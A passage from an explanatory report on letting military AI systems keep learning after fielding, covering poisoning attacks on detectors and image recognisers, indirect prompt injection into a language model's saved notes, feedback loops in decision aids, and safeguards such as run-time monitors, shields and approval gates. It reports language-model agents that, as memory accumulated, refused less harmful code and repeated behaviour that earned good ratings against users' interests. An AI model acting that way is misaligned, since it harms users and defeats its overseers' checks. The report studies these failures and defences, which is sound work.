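|---|---|---|
| None | 0 knots | 15.0 knots |
| 5% | 0.26 knots | 15.3 knots |
| 10% | 0.56 knots | 15.6 knots |
| 20% | 1.25 knots | 16.3 knots |
| 50% | 5 knots | 20.0 knots |

This version of the formula assumes that the detector keeps learning from all the ordinary boats. If the average rises far enough, slow boats start setting off the alarm, and the detector stops learning from them, so they no longer pull the average back down. Kloft and Laskov therefore derived a second limit for a detector that stops learning when false alarms become too frequent. When the permitted rate of false alarms is low, the two limits are almost the same.

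They tested the theory on recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The formula predicted that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. In a simulation of the one with the 15.2% prediction, the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The predicted shares are low because the attacks already looked almost normal to the detector, so the attacker had to shift the average only slightly. A well-disguised vehicle could have the same advantage.

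The limit also depends on ordinary traffic staying the same and making up much of the total, and an army can't rely on either in war. Most military vehicles that a drone films behind enemy lines belong to the enemy. If the drone learns mainly from them, s is close to 1 and the formula sets no useful limit.

### Experiments on networks and images

Many detectors track patterns across many measurements, and attackers can shift those too. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learned the usual pattern of traffic on Abilene, a network of 12 sites, and flagged departures from it. Their simulated attacker controlled one site and planned to flood part of the network the following week. Adding irregular junk traffic beforehand made large swings look normal to the detector. An average of 10% extra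 traffic along the chosen route raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. An attacker who instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence for the same type of detector. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the defence uses a median, which a few extreme values barely affect, to measure how much traffic varies.

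The image experiments concern test-time adaptation, in which a recogniser learns without labels. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on six such methods. All six process images in batches and rescale the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the whole batch, so a few extreme images can change how the network classifies the others in the batch.

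Wu and colleagues put 10 malicious images into batches of 200 to try to make the recogniser give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. They succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the method, without altering the chosen image. In another test, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the remaining images from 48% to 79% for the simplest method. When they disguised 20 malicious images as snowy pictures among other snowy pictures, the attack still succeeded in at least 64% of trials.

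These results show how strong an attack can be under favourable conditions. Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch, as an insider might. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that assuming access to a model's current parameters is overly optimistic, especially when they keep changing, and that attackers who know less should be tested. An enemy in the field would also have to use physical objects rather than edit pixels. With the simplest of the six methods, the damage lasts for only one batch, because the recogniser computes fresh statistics for the next 200 images. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an enemy could briefly disrupt an adapting recogniser than that he could teach it something lasting.

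Attackers have poisoned civilian systems outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Other attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In a third case, attackers submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, so that the VirusTotal service misclassified the family. All three systems kept updating from data that outsiders could supply.

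None of these cases comes from a battlefield. No weapon is publicly known to learn new targets during a mission, so enemies may have had no such system to poison. An army that suffered such an attack would also have little reason to announce it.

### When the enemy also supplies the feedback

A cognitive radar, which uses each echo to shape its next pulse, reveals information about itself when it transmits. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adversarial Radar Inference*, studies how an observer could tell from these transmissions whether a radar is adapting and predict what it will do next. Krishnamurthy, Pattanayak and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Adversarial Radar Inference*, apply a method economists use to infer what shoppers value from what they buy at different prices. An observer can use it to infer a radar's priorities from how it allocates its beams and designs its signals.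 The paper also discusses interference that confuses the radar and forces it to change its signal.

Interference could mislead a radar without poisoning it. If the radar adapts under fixed rules, it may return to its old behaviour when the interference stops. But if the radar also learns, an enemy who knows its priorities can better predict which experiences would change its behaviour.

The jammer that chose among four techniques is easier to mislead, because it measures its success by how the enemy radar behaves. Suppose the radar's crew pretend to lose the aircraft whenever the jammer tries spot jamming, which actually works 10% of the time. After the opening round, the jammer estimates that spot jamming always works and uses it for the remaining 20 attempts. It records 20 successes, of which on average only 2 are real. The trick would help the crew only if they could keep following the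 aircraft in some other way.

Learning that relies on a system's own sensors is much harder to poison. A drone that relearns how to fly with a damaged propeller gets its feedback from its own movement, which an enemy has few ways to influence. Learning to protect a radio network falls in between, because an enemy could time its jamming to make a weak protective strategy look good.

An enemy can also target systems that save notes for a language model. NIST's taxonomy includes *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a document or web page. If the software saves the planted text to its memory, the text can affect answers long after the original page is gone. The enemy may not need hidden instructions. If he used white vans as real ambulances at the northern crossing for a week, the system might save a note that white vans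 there were ambulances, and he could then move missiles in similar vans. An analyst who noticed the trick could at least delete the note.

### What the defences cost in speed

*Filtering* removes suspicious examples before the system learns from them. One early filter in Vassilev and colleagues' survey tests each example and leaves out those that make the model less accurate. This takes extra computing and some reliable labels, which a drone may not have. Filters are also poor at distinguishing a trick from a real change. New netting looks unusual, so a strict filter might discard the images the drone needs, while a loose filter would let through a gradual attack in which every step looks normal.

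Filtering a fleet's shared updates has the same drawback. Suppose two drones report a parameter of 0.40 and 0.42, and the enemy uses a captured drone to report 2.00. The average is 0.94, but the median is 0.42, so the false report doesn't mislead a server that uses the median. Now suppose nobody has captured a drone, and the reports are 0.32, 0.42 and 0.40. Only the first drone has learned correctly about the decoy. The median is 0.40, so the fleet doesn't adopt its lesson until more drones learn the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues also report that determined attackers can get past such rules by making their false updates look less unusual.

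*Limits on update size* slow the enemy and the system's own adaptation in the same proportion. If the harbour sensor used n = 2,000 instead of 200, the enemy would need 2,000 boats to move the average by 5 knots. But if all the ordinary boats began travelling at 13 knots, the sensor would need about 4,600 boats to cover 90% of the change, compared with about 460 when n = 200.

*Trusted reference data* keep the model close to what its developers have checked. Wu and colleagues blended the statistics of each new batch with those from the original training. When they gave the original statistics 60% of the weight and used a recogniser hardened against hostile images, attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded only about 20% of the time. Accuracy began to fall only when that weight exceeded 60%. They warn that attacks with a larger number of malicious images could still succeed. The method also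 limits adaptation, which would matter more in places very unlike the training data.

The labelled images a drone carries to check its updates may not reveal a targeted attack. If none of them shows the launcher the enemy wants to hide, a poisoned update can pass every test. Before the drone can carry pictures of a new launcher, someone must obtain and label them, which could take days.

*Delayed adoption* gives people or software time to notice an attack. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. A rise in false alarms can reveal poisoning. In the harbour example, an average of 15 knots would make every boat slower than 10 knots set off the alarm. The detector could then stop learning and return to an earlier version.

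A one-day delay does little harm if conditions change monthly, but it cancels the benefit of learning if they change daily. On most drones, it also means the system updates between missions rather than during them. An enemy could exploit the safeguard by deliberately causing false alarms until the system stops learning, then introducing new decoys.

### Is a frozen model an easier target?

Supporters of learning in use can reply that a frozen model doesn't change, so enemy troops can practise fooling it on a captured drone. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers who can only submit inputs and see the answers often need fewer than 1,000 tries to fool a model. Finding netting that works in the field is harder than editing an image, but the troops would probably not need advanced methods. A study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages found that real attackers relied on simple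 tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

If the drones kept learning, they would gradually diverge from the captured one, and a decoy that fooled it might stop working on the others. This is an advantage, and it is part of why attackers seldom know a learning model's current parameters.

However, learning may not change the drones enough to defeat decoys designed using a captured one. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers can often fool one model with inputs they designed for another, partly because different models learn similar boundaries between categories. After a few days of small updates, a drone would probably still resemble the captured one more closely than two separately trained models resemble each other, so many decoys would still work. A force could also keep its models changing without online learning by replacing frozen versions at times the enemy can't predict.

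The balance also depends on whether the drones share what they learn. If each drone learns separately, a staged trick affects only the drones that saw it, whereas a decoy that fools a frozen version can fool the whole fleet. If the drones share their updates, the wrong lesson can spread to the whole fleet too. Sharing also makes the drones more alike, so a decoy that fools one is more likely to fool the rest.

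## Is it different when the system only advises?

In one respect, learning during use is safer in a decision aid than in a weapon, because a person can refuse a bad recommendation. But that person sees only what the aid shows them, and their responses may become its next training data, so the aid can influence the people who are supposed to correct it. It can also change faster than they learn its weaknesses, and the behavior of an aid built on a language model can change even while its parameters stay the same.

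### What the person can catch

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR policy paper (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), describes decision aids that pick out high-value targets, search surveillance data for threats, and compare possible plans within limits that people set. Some use large language models.

There is a clear case for letting advisory systems keep learning during operations. If a target-nomination aid learns to identify buses as tanks, an analyst can look at the picture and reject the nomination. Her rejection also provides a label that the aid can learn from, which a drone cut off from its operator does not get. If the aid runs at a headquarters, engineers can log every change and restore an earlier version.

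This argument works well when the person has time, sees all the options and has information the aid lacks. A planning officer who knows the roads can spot an impossible route. The argument is weaker for a threat-warning aid, which may give a crew only seconds to decide about an incoming object. People also tend to accept automated advice even when it is wrong, which is known as *automation bias*.

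The argument that human reviewers will catch the system's mistakes fails for omissions, as it does when an operator approves a drone's strikes. If an advisory system ranks 10,000 vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers, and analysts have time to check only the top 50, they won't see a launcher ranked 4,000th.

### How a ranking hardens

Suppose the analysts accept 20 of those 50 vehicles as launchers and reject the other 30. Overnight the aid retrains on their decisions, and the next morning it gives a higher rank to vehicles that resemble the 20. The top 50 now contains more vehicles of the kind the analysts accepted before, and they accept more of them, which gives the aid more examples of that kind. Launchers of another kind stay far down the list, where nobody labels them. If the aid counts every unexamined vehicle as a rejection, it will learn to rank them even lower.

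The system also learns from alerts that analysts wrongly accept. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that an intelligence system may treat armed people as threats in places where carrying weapons is an accepted custom. If hurried analysts accept some of those alerts, retraining will reinforce the mistake, and the alerts will be recorded as approved by people.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses such a loop mathematically for software that sends police patrols where it expects crime. It uses an urn of coloured balls, a standard model in probability that is easy to adapt to a military example.

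Suppose a decision aid assigns analysts to watch drone video of either a northern or a southern valley. It uses an urn that holds one ball for each launcher they have found, white for the north and black for the south. Before each hour of work, the aid draws a ball at random, assigns an analyst to the matching valley, and puts the ball back. If the analyst finds a launcher, the aid adds another ball of the same colour.

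Suppose there is one ball of each colour at the start, and an hour of video is equally likely to show a launcher in either valley. Each valley's long-run share of the hours is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, though the aid ought to divide them equally. There is a one-in-five chance that one valley ends up with more than 90% of the hours. This happens because a lucky early find brings a valley more hours, which bring more finds. The same would happen if neither valley had any launchers and the analysts mistook water tankers for launchers equally often in both.

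If the rates differ, the urn eventually sends everyone to the valley with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues point out that this happens even with rates of 10% and 11%. But that result assumes unlimited time. Starting from ten balls of each colour, it would typically take more than 300 billion finds for the higher-rate valley to reach a 90% share, so such a small gap would hardly matter in a war.

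A wider gap between the two rates matters much sooner. Suppose an hour of video has a 10% chance of showing a launcher in the north and a 20% chance in the south. Each time the number of white balls doubles, the number of black balls typically quadruples. The table shows this typical path, leaving out random variation, and then shows what happens if the enemy moves its launchers so that the two rates swap.

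| | White balls (north) | Black balls (south) | South's share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After 250 hours | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| After 4,800 hours | 90 | 810 | 90% |
| 100,800 hours after the rates swap | 7,290 | 7,290 | 50% |

A team that watched 160 hours of video a day would reach the 90% split in a month. After the launchers moved, it would need another 21 months just to get back to an even split.

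An aid that discards old finds would usually recover faster, but it could lose its last white ball and never send anyone north again. Ensign and colleagues tested forgetting with data from Oakland, California, by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing in every round. Based on estimated drug use in two areas, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulated urn ended up giving it 100%. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, whose patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

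Information from outside the loop helps, such as residents' calls in policing or, in the two valleys, what might be reports from ground troops. If these reports reflected the true rates and counted as much as the analysts' finds, Ensign and colleagues' formula would give the south 73% of the hours in the long run. The south's share of the launchers found per hour is 67%, so the reports would remove most of the error.

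Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that removes the error in their model. The more often the software sends people to an area, the larger the share of that area's finds it leaves out of its training data. With 90% of the hours in the south, 100 hours would typically produce 18 southern finds and 1 northern one. The aid would train on a tenth of the southern finds and nine-tenths of the northern ones, or 1.8 and 0.9 on average, which matches the true two-to-one ratio. Commanders would still hear about every launcher found, but the aid would learn from an average of 2.7 finds instead of 19, so it would adapt more slowly.

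### What carries over to targeting

Ensign and colleagues judged patrols by whether each area's share of them matched its share of the crime. A commander hunting launchers may prefer to concentrate on the valley where an hour of searching turns up twice as many. For her, the main harm comes later, when the launchers move and hardly anyone is watching the other valley.

The urn's simplifications could also make the loop look too strong or too weak. The urn stores only counts, whereas a real aid learns what launchers look like, so a find in the south can help it recognise one in the north. But the urn's random draw always leaves some chance of an hour in the north as long as one white ball remains, while analysts who stop reading a list after 50 entries will never see entry 51. The basic urn also assumes that every find is real and that the rates stay fixed, but analysts make mistakes, and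 an enemy who notices where the drones fly will put his launchers somewhere else.

The 21 months are therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any military aid. The same mechanism should operate wherever an aid selects what people examine and then learns mainly from what they find. A unit can weaken this effect by having analysts check some vehicles chosen at random from the whole list, but they would spend most of that time looking at lorries.

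### When the operator's knowledge goes out of date

An operator's knowledge of an aid's mistakes can go out of date, just as a drone crew's can. Suppose a threat-warning aid classifies 100 radar tracks and gets 80 right. The 20 it gets wrong are all flocks of birds at dawn. The operator knows this, so she checks the 20 dawn tracks herself and gets 18 right, bringing the total to 98.

An update then raises the aid's own score by 10, to 90. The aid now classifies birds correctly but misclassifies 10 light aircraft in the afternoon. The operator still checks the 20 dawn tracks, getting 18 right, and accepts the aid's answers on the other 80, of which 70 are right. Together they get 88 tracks right, 10 fewer than before the update.

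Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that teams of real people and an AI performed significantly worse when an update changed where the AI made mistakes and so broke users' expectations. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that performance eventually recovers as users learn the new pattern. Users might never have time to learn it if the aid changes every night.

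Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for a user's inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. In his example, a doctor enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The later diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Copies of a system that learn separately can disagree in the same way. This would confuse an officer who moved between two headquarters using different copies, but it could also alert both headquarters to an error.

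Showing users the aid's reasons may not solve this. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had online participants judge, with AI advice, whether mushrooms were poisonous and whether borrowers would default. Partway through, the explanations changed but the recommendations did not. Participants noticed the change, and it could alter how much they said they trusted the AI, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that it affected how often participants followed the advice. Because the recommendations stayed the same, the experiment could not show whether explanations help people notice new errors.

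In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell if their own corrections have improved a system. They asked 280 lay participants to correct a simple agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small board. After each round, the software switched to whichever of several pre-trained versions best matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. In a group that received every update automatically, about a third of the updates failed to improve the agent's average score across 18 boards.

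Some participants compared the old and new agents on the board they had just corrected. When an update was harmful overall, they chose the better agent only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Others watched the two agents on the board where their scores differed most and chose correctly 73% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

An analyst who marks tanks under new camouflage netting, and then sees the aid find such tanks, is in much the same position as the participants who watched the same board. She would benefit more from seeing the vehicles that the old and new versions of the aid classify differently, but only if someone could tell which version was right. Trained analysts might also do better than lay participants playing an unfamiliar game.

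### How a language-model aid changes without retraining

Saved notes, like the one about white vans at the northern crossing, can change a language-model aid's answers without retraining, and so can retrieved documents and saved instructions. *Retrieval* searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that seem most relevant, so a planning assistant may recommend a different road after someone uploads a new intelligence summary. *Saved instructions* are text that the software sends with every request. If an officer adds "prefer the fastest option" to a shared assistant, the line may change the plans of colleagues who don't know it is there.

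Engineers could restore the earlier behaviour by removing the added text, as long as the system kept a dated copy of everything it added to the context.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, that keep learning from their own work. It uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that nobody intended. In one experiment, a coding agent completed three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the repairs, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. Its parameters had not changed, and no attacker had planted anything in its memory.

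Another experiment simulated a customer-service agent that remembered how customers rated it. Its behaviour on test requests was stable through round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This was one simulated run with 10 test requests at each check, so the timing means little, but it shows that a single experience can change an agent's behaviour after it has passed a check.

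Shao and colleagues then gave seven leading models of the time hand-written histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In over 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, although this went against the interests of the user or the organisation. In one case, a medical assistant told a person with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Without the histories, the models made no such errors. The researchers wrote the histories to test for this weakness, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

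The military equivalent would be a planning assistant that remembers which plans commanders approved. If commanders tended to approve short plans with few warnings, the assistant might start leaving out warnings about civilians. Each commander would still make the final decision, but with less of the information needed to make it well.

Systems that retrain their own parameters also became less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. They found that safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even when the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information.

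The remedies tested helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, also still below its starting level.

These experiments on refunds and harmful code show that testing an assistant with an empty memory can miss faults that appear after weeks of use. To catch such faults, testers would have to include the notes, documents and instructions that users have added since the last test. The experiments don't measure how a military assistant would behave, because military planning is very different from the tasks they covered.

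## Can learning after fielding be kept within safe limits?

Engineers can set firm limits on a learning system for anything its sensors measure reliably, such as speed, altitude, position or radio signal power. They cannot limit its mistakes about what an object is in the same way, because checking whether a vehicle is civilian takes the same kind of recognition that may have failed. Statistical tests and human approval can make such mistakes rarer, but they need labelled examples and time, which are scarce in war.

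### Freezing the choice of targets

The simplest proposal is to freeze the part of a weapon that selects targets and let other parts learn. A drone could learn to fly with a damaged propeller or filter out a new kind of radio noise, while its target recogniser stays at the tested version. The recogniser then produces the same output for the same image on every flight, so earlier tests still apply to it.

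This works only if nothing the drone learns elsewhere changes the images that reach the recogniser. Suppose the toy recogniser's parameter stays at 0.40, and it reports a tank when the score is above 0.70. A bus with a heat contrast of 1.65 scores 0.66, so the drone ignores it. An adaptive filter in the camera then learns to raise contrast by 10% to make up for dust. The bus now has a contrast of about 1.82 and scores 0.73, so the drone reports a tank, although the recogniser has not changed.

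Designers could give the recogniser its own unfiltered images, but it would then lose the benefit of the filtering. Adaptive navigation also affects targeting, because a drone that learns a new route sees different vehicles. A frozen recogniser also remains as easy to fool with new camouflage netting as before, so this proposal gives up the benefit that advocates of learning most want.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

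For parts that do keep learning, *run-time assurance* adds a simple, verified monitor that can override them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-known design, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. If a monitor detects that the aircraft is about to breach a safety limit, a switch hands control to a backup that engineers have verified. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

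The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Under one rule in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the monitor works out what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more control interval before the backup took over. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a border at 20 metres per second, and its monitor checks ten times a second. The drone covers 2 metres in one interval, and the backup turn carries it another 50 metres forward before it is flying parallel to the border, so it needs 52 metres in still air. If its measured position could be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor must switch before the measured distance falls below 62 metres.

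This calculation doesn't depend on what the complex controller has learned, so the drone would still turn back in time even if the controller had changed completely in the past hour. An online update is in effect an unverified upgrade, and *S3A* (2012) notes that Simplex can support safe upgrades to a complex controller. The paper also uses the design to protect against a controller infected with malware.

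The guarantee fails if the backup or the switching logic doesn't run correctly, or if the sensors are wrong. If jamming shifts the drone's estimated position by 500 metres, the monitor can let it cross the border. The backup also needs a safe manoeuvre to perform. A fighter near the ground can usually pull up, but a drone between two buildings may have no single response that is safe from every position.

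In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs, and prove that the design is safe. In one case study, it prevents collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally issue unsafe commands.

### Shields that remove forbidden actions

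A *shield* applies the same idea to each choice made by a program that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing the shield either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it checks each choice and replaces only the unsafe ones.

Suppose a drone has 25 minutes of battery left, and the learner proposes flying five minutes further out. The drone would then have 20 minutes of battery for the flight home, which would take 16 minutes in still air but 23 against the strongest wind in the shield's model, so the shield blocks the extra leg. The learner can still choose any route that leaves the drone enough battery to get home in that wind.

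*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) states the guarantee formally. A state is safe if the controller has some strategy that keeps the system within safe states forever, regardless of what the environment does. This guarantee covers only events that the model includes, so a wind stronger than any in the model could still bring a drone down.

Recent work has made shields easier to build. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates the model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. One test agent had to avoid lava on slippery ground, and another had to avoid an adversary. The shield assumed that the adversary would make the worst possible moves, so the agent could concentrate on its task instead of learning avoidance by getting caught. A real enemy, however, would look for moves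 outside the model, which the test adversary could not make.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which dates from 2017, tried to connect such monitors to the evidence engineers collect before fielding. It treated a learning system's safety argument as provisional at the design stage and aimed to keep checking and updating it during operation. This approach suits a system that changes, but each check still needs something the system can measure.

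### Two aircraft that adapted in flight

Flight control should be the easiest function to keep within safe limits, because an aircraft can measure its own movement many times a second. But the two best-documented American trials had mixed results, and one ended in a death.

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. The third one built had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which adjusted how strongly the control surfaces responded. The system followed fixed rules, so in the terms used here it adapted without learning. On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

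Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control repeatedly told him he was on course. The aircraft went into a spin, came out of it after three turns, and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

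Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the oscillations destroyed the aircraft. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, focus on the controller. They reproduce the accident with a detailed computer model and propose a "provably correct" adaptive design. A photo caption from Edwards Air Force Base, *X-15 in flight*, quotes a NASA report that blamed a "non-robust adaptive controller". These accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since the aircraft got into trouble because of the electrical fault and broke up because of the controller.

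The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum strength. As a safeguard, the pilot could turn it off. Adams was supposed to do so when he switched to manual control, but the evidence suggests that he forgot under an extremely heavy workload. An automatic monitor could have detected the control surfaces swinging at their maximum rate, though it would have had only 17 seconds and would have needed a working backup to switch to. The accident is therefore a better argument for automatic limits than for relying on a person to intervene. NASA did not give up on adaptive control, and *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the agency's adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15 design.

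In 2006, NASA tested a neural network that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes how the team simulated a failure by locking one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. When the aircraft did not respond as intended, the network adjusted its weights to reduce the error. The team limited the size of the weights and had safety monitors in the flight computers. To keep the network from continually adapting to small errors, the team also used a *dead zone*, which made it ignore errors below 120% of those seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

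Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Learning generally improved the pitch response, and in one case it cut unwanted roll by about 30%, but it did not consistently improve the ratings. One pilot rated fine tracking 3 or 4 with the failure and no learning, but with learning he rated sideways handling 7 in two of three tests because the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as he tried to correct it.

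Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to one learned weight and calculated that changing another from −0.15 to −0.50 would have restored a normal response. The network never made that change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone. Another weight reached its limit, which may have prevented better control in pitch. The safeguards that kept the network from learning too much therefore also kept it from correcting a problem it had helped cause. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes later work to improve the method on the same type of aircraft.

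### A statistical gate

A *statistical gate* checks updates rather than actions. It allows a new version to be installed only if a test shows, at a chosen confidence level, that the new version is no worse than the old one. Philip Thomas and colleagues have built learning algorithms that work this way, returning no new version when the evidence is too weak.

Suppose analysts label 1,000 new images and run both versions of a recogniser on them.

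| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The old version gets 90% right and the new one 93%, a gain of 3 percentage points. Part of that gain could be luck. Only the 70 images on which one version was right and the other wrong affect the comparison, and the standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary between samples, is:

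*√(70 − 30² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.83 percentage points*

For 95% confidence, the gate subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the gain:

*3.0 − 1.645 × 0.83 ≈ 1.6 percentage points*

This lower bound is above zero, so the gate installs the update. If the analysts had only 100 images and got the same proportions, the standard error would be about 2.6 points and the lower bound about −1.3. The gate would reject the update because the evidence could not rule out a loss.

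If the new version is no better than the old one, it has about a 5% chance of passing. That holds only if the labels are correct, nobody trained on the test images, and those images resemble what the drone will meet next. The gate also measures only overall accuracy, and the 20 images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong might all show ambulances. Analysts could set a separate gate for ambulances, but the test set might contain only 50 of them. Even if the new version made no mistakes on those 50, the 3/n rule would only show that its error rate on ambulances was below 6%.

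### How good test results can add up to a decline

With few labels, a strict gate rejects many useful updates. A looser option is the *non-inferiority test*, often used in medical research, which accepts a new treatment if it is unlikely to be worse than the old one by more than a set margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the update tested on 100 images would pass, because −1.3 is above −2. But if each new version is really one point worse than the last, ten updates can take a recogniser from 90% to 80%, even if they all pass. Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

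Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. In one simulation, each proposed version lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each change was acceptable under a 5-point margin, but every two changes lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

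The table compares several approval rules. The first two columns give sensitivity at the end of a simulation, and the last gives the average over the whole simulation.

| Approval rule | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve and worsen in turn | Every update is much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
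| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance across approved updates. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% over about nine of them. Comparing updates only with the original version prevented most of this decline. But if the software had already improved on a weak original, a later update could lose much of that gain and still seem acceptable in the comparison.

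The last row is one of the two procedures that Feng and colleagues propose. It requires each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also keeps an error budget, which in these simulations capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new set of tests uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once those tests leave the window. The other procedure gives developers extra budget when a version proves clearly better than earlier ones. It was nearly as safe and slightly faster, averaging 75.7% in the last column.

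Both procedures prevented bio-creep, but neither works well if conditions change so much that the ranking of versions keeps reversing. In a simulation of this, the proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at times. The procedure in the last row ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Over the whole run the gap was smaller, 69% against 71%. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the rankings are reasonably stable before using either procedure. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) similarly notes that such error control holds only while the data come from the same distribution.

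That is a serious problem for military use, because forces want to update their models precisely when the enemy has changed something. A version that has learned the enemy's new netting may do better in the comparison and then do worse when the enemy returns to the old netting. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their two procedures can't control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest that experts might carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A force at war would probably need such reviews far more often.

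### Trial runs, resets and signatures

In a *shadow run*, the new version processes live data alongside the old one, but only the old version's output is used, so the new one can do no harm during the trial. This works well for a recogniser, since both versions can label the same video. It works less well for a controller, because if a drone follows the old version's commands, testers can't see where the new version's commands would have taken it. In either case, someone has to decide which version was right when they disagree.

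*Rollback* restores an earlier version after something goes wrong. It can restore the parameters exactly if the system has kept a copy, but it can't undo a strike, and other drones may already have learned from the faulty version. It also needs a trigger, such as a sign that the system has drifted. An Air Force solicitation for battle-management AI called research on detecting drift "still in its infancy" and asked companies to integrate existing methods, even rudimentary ones (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2024).

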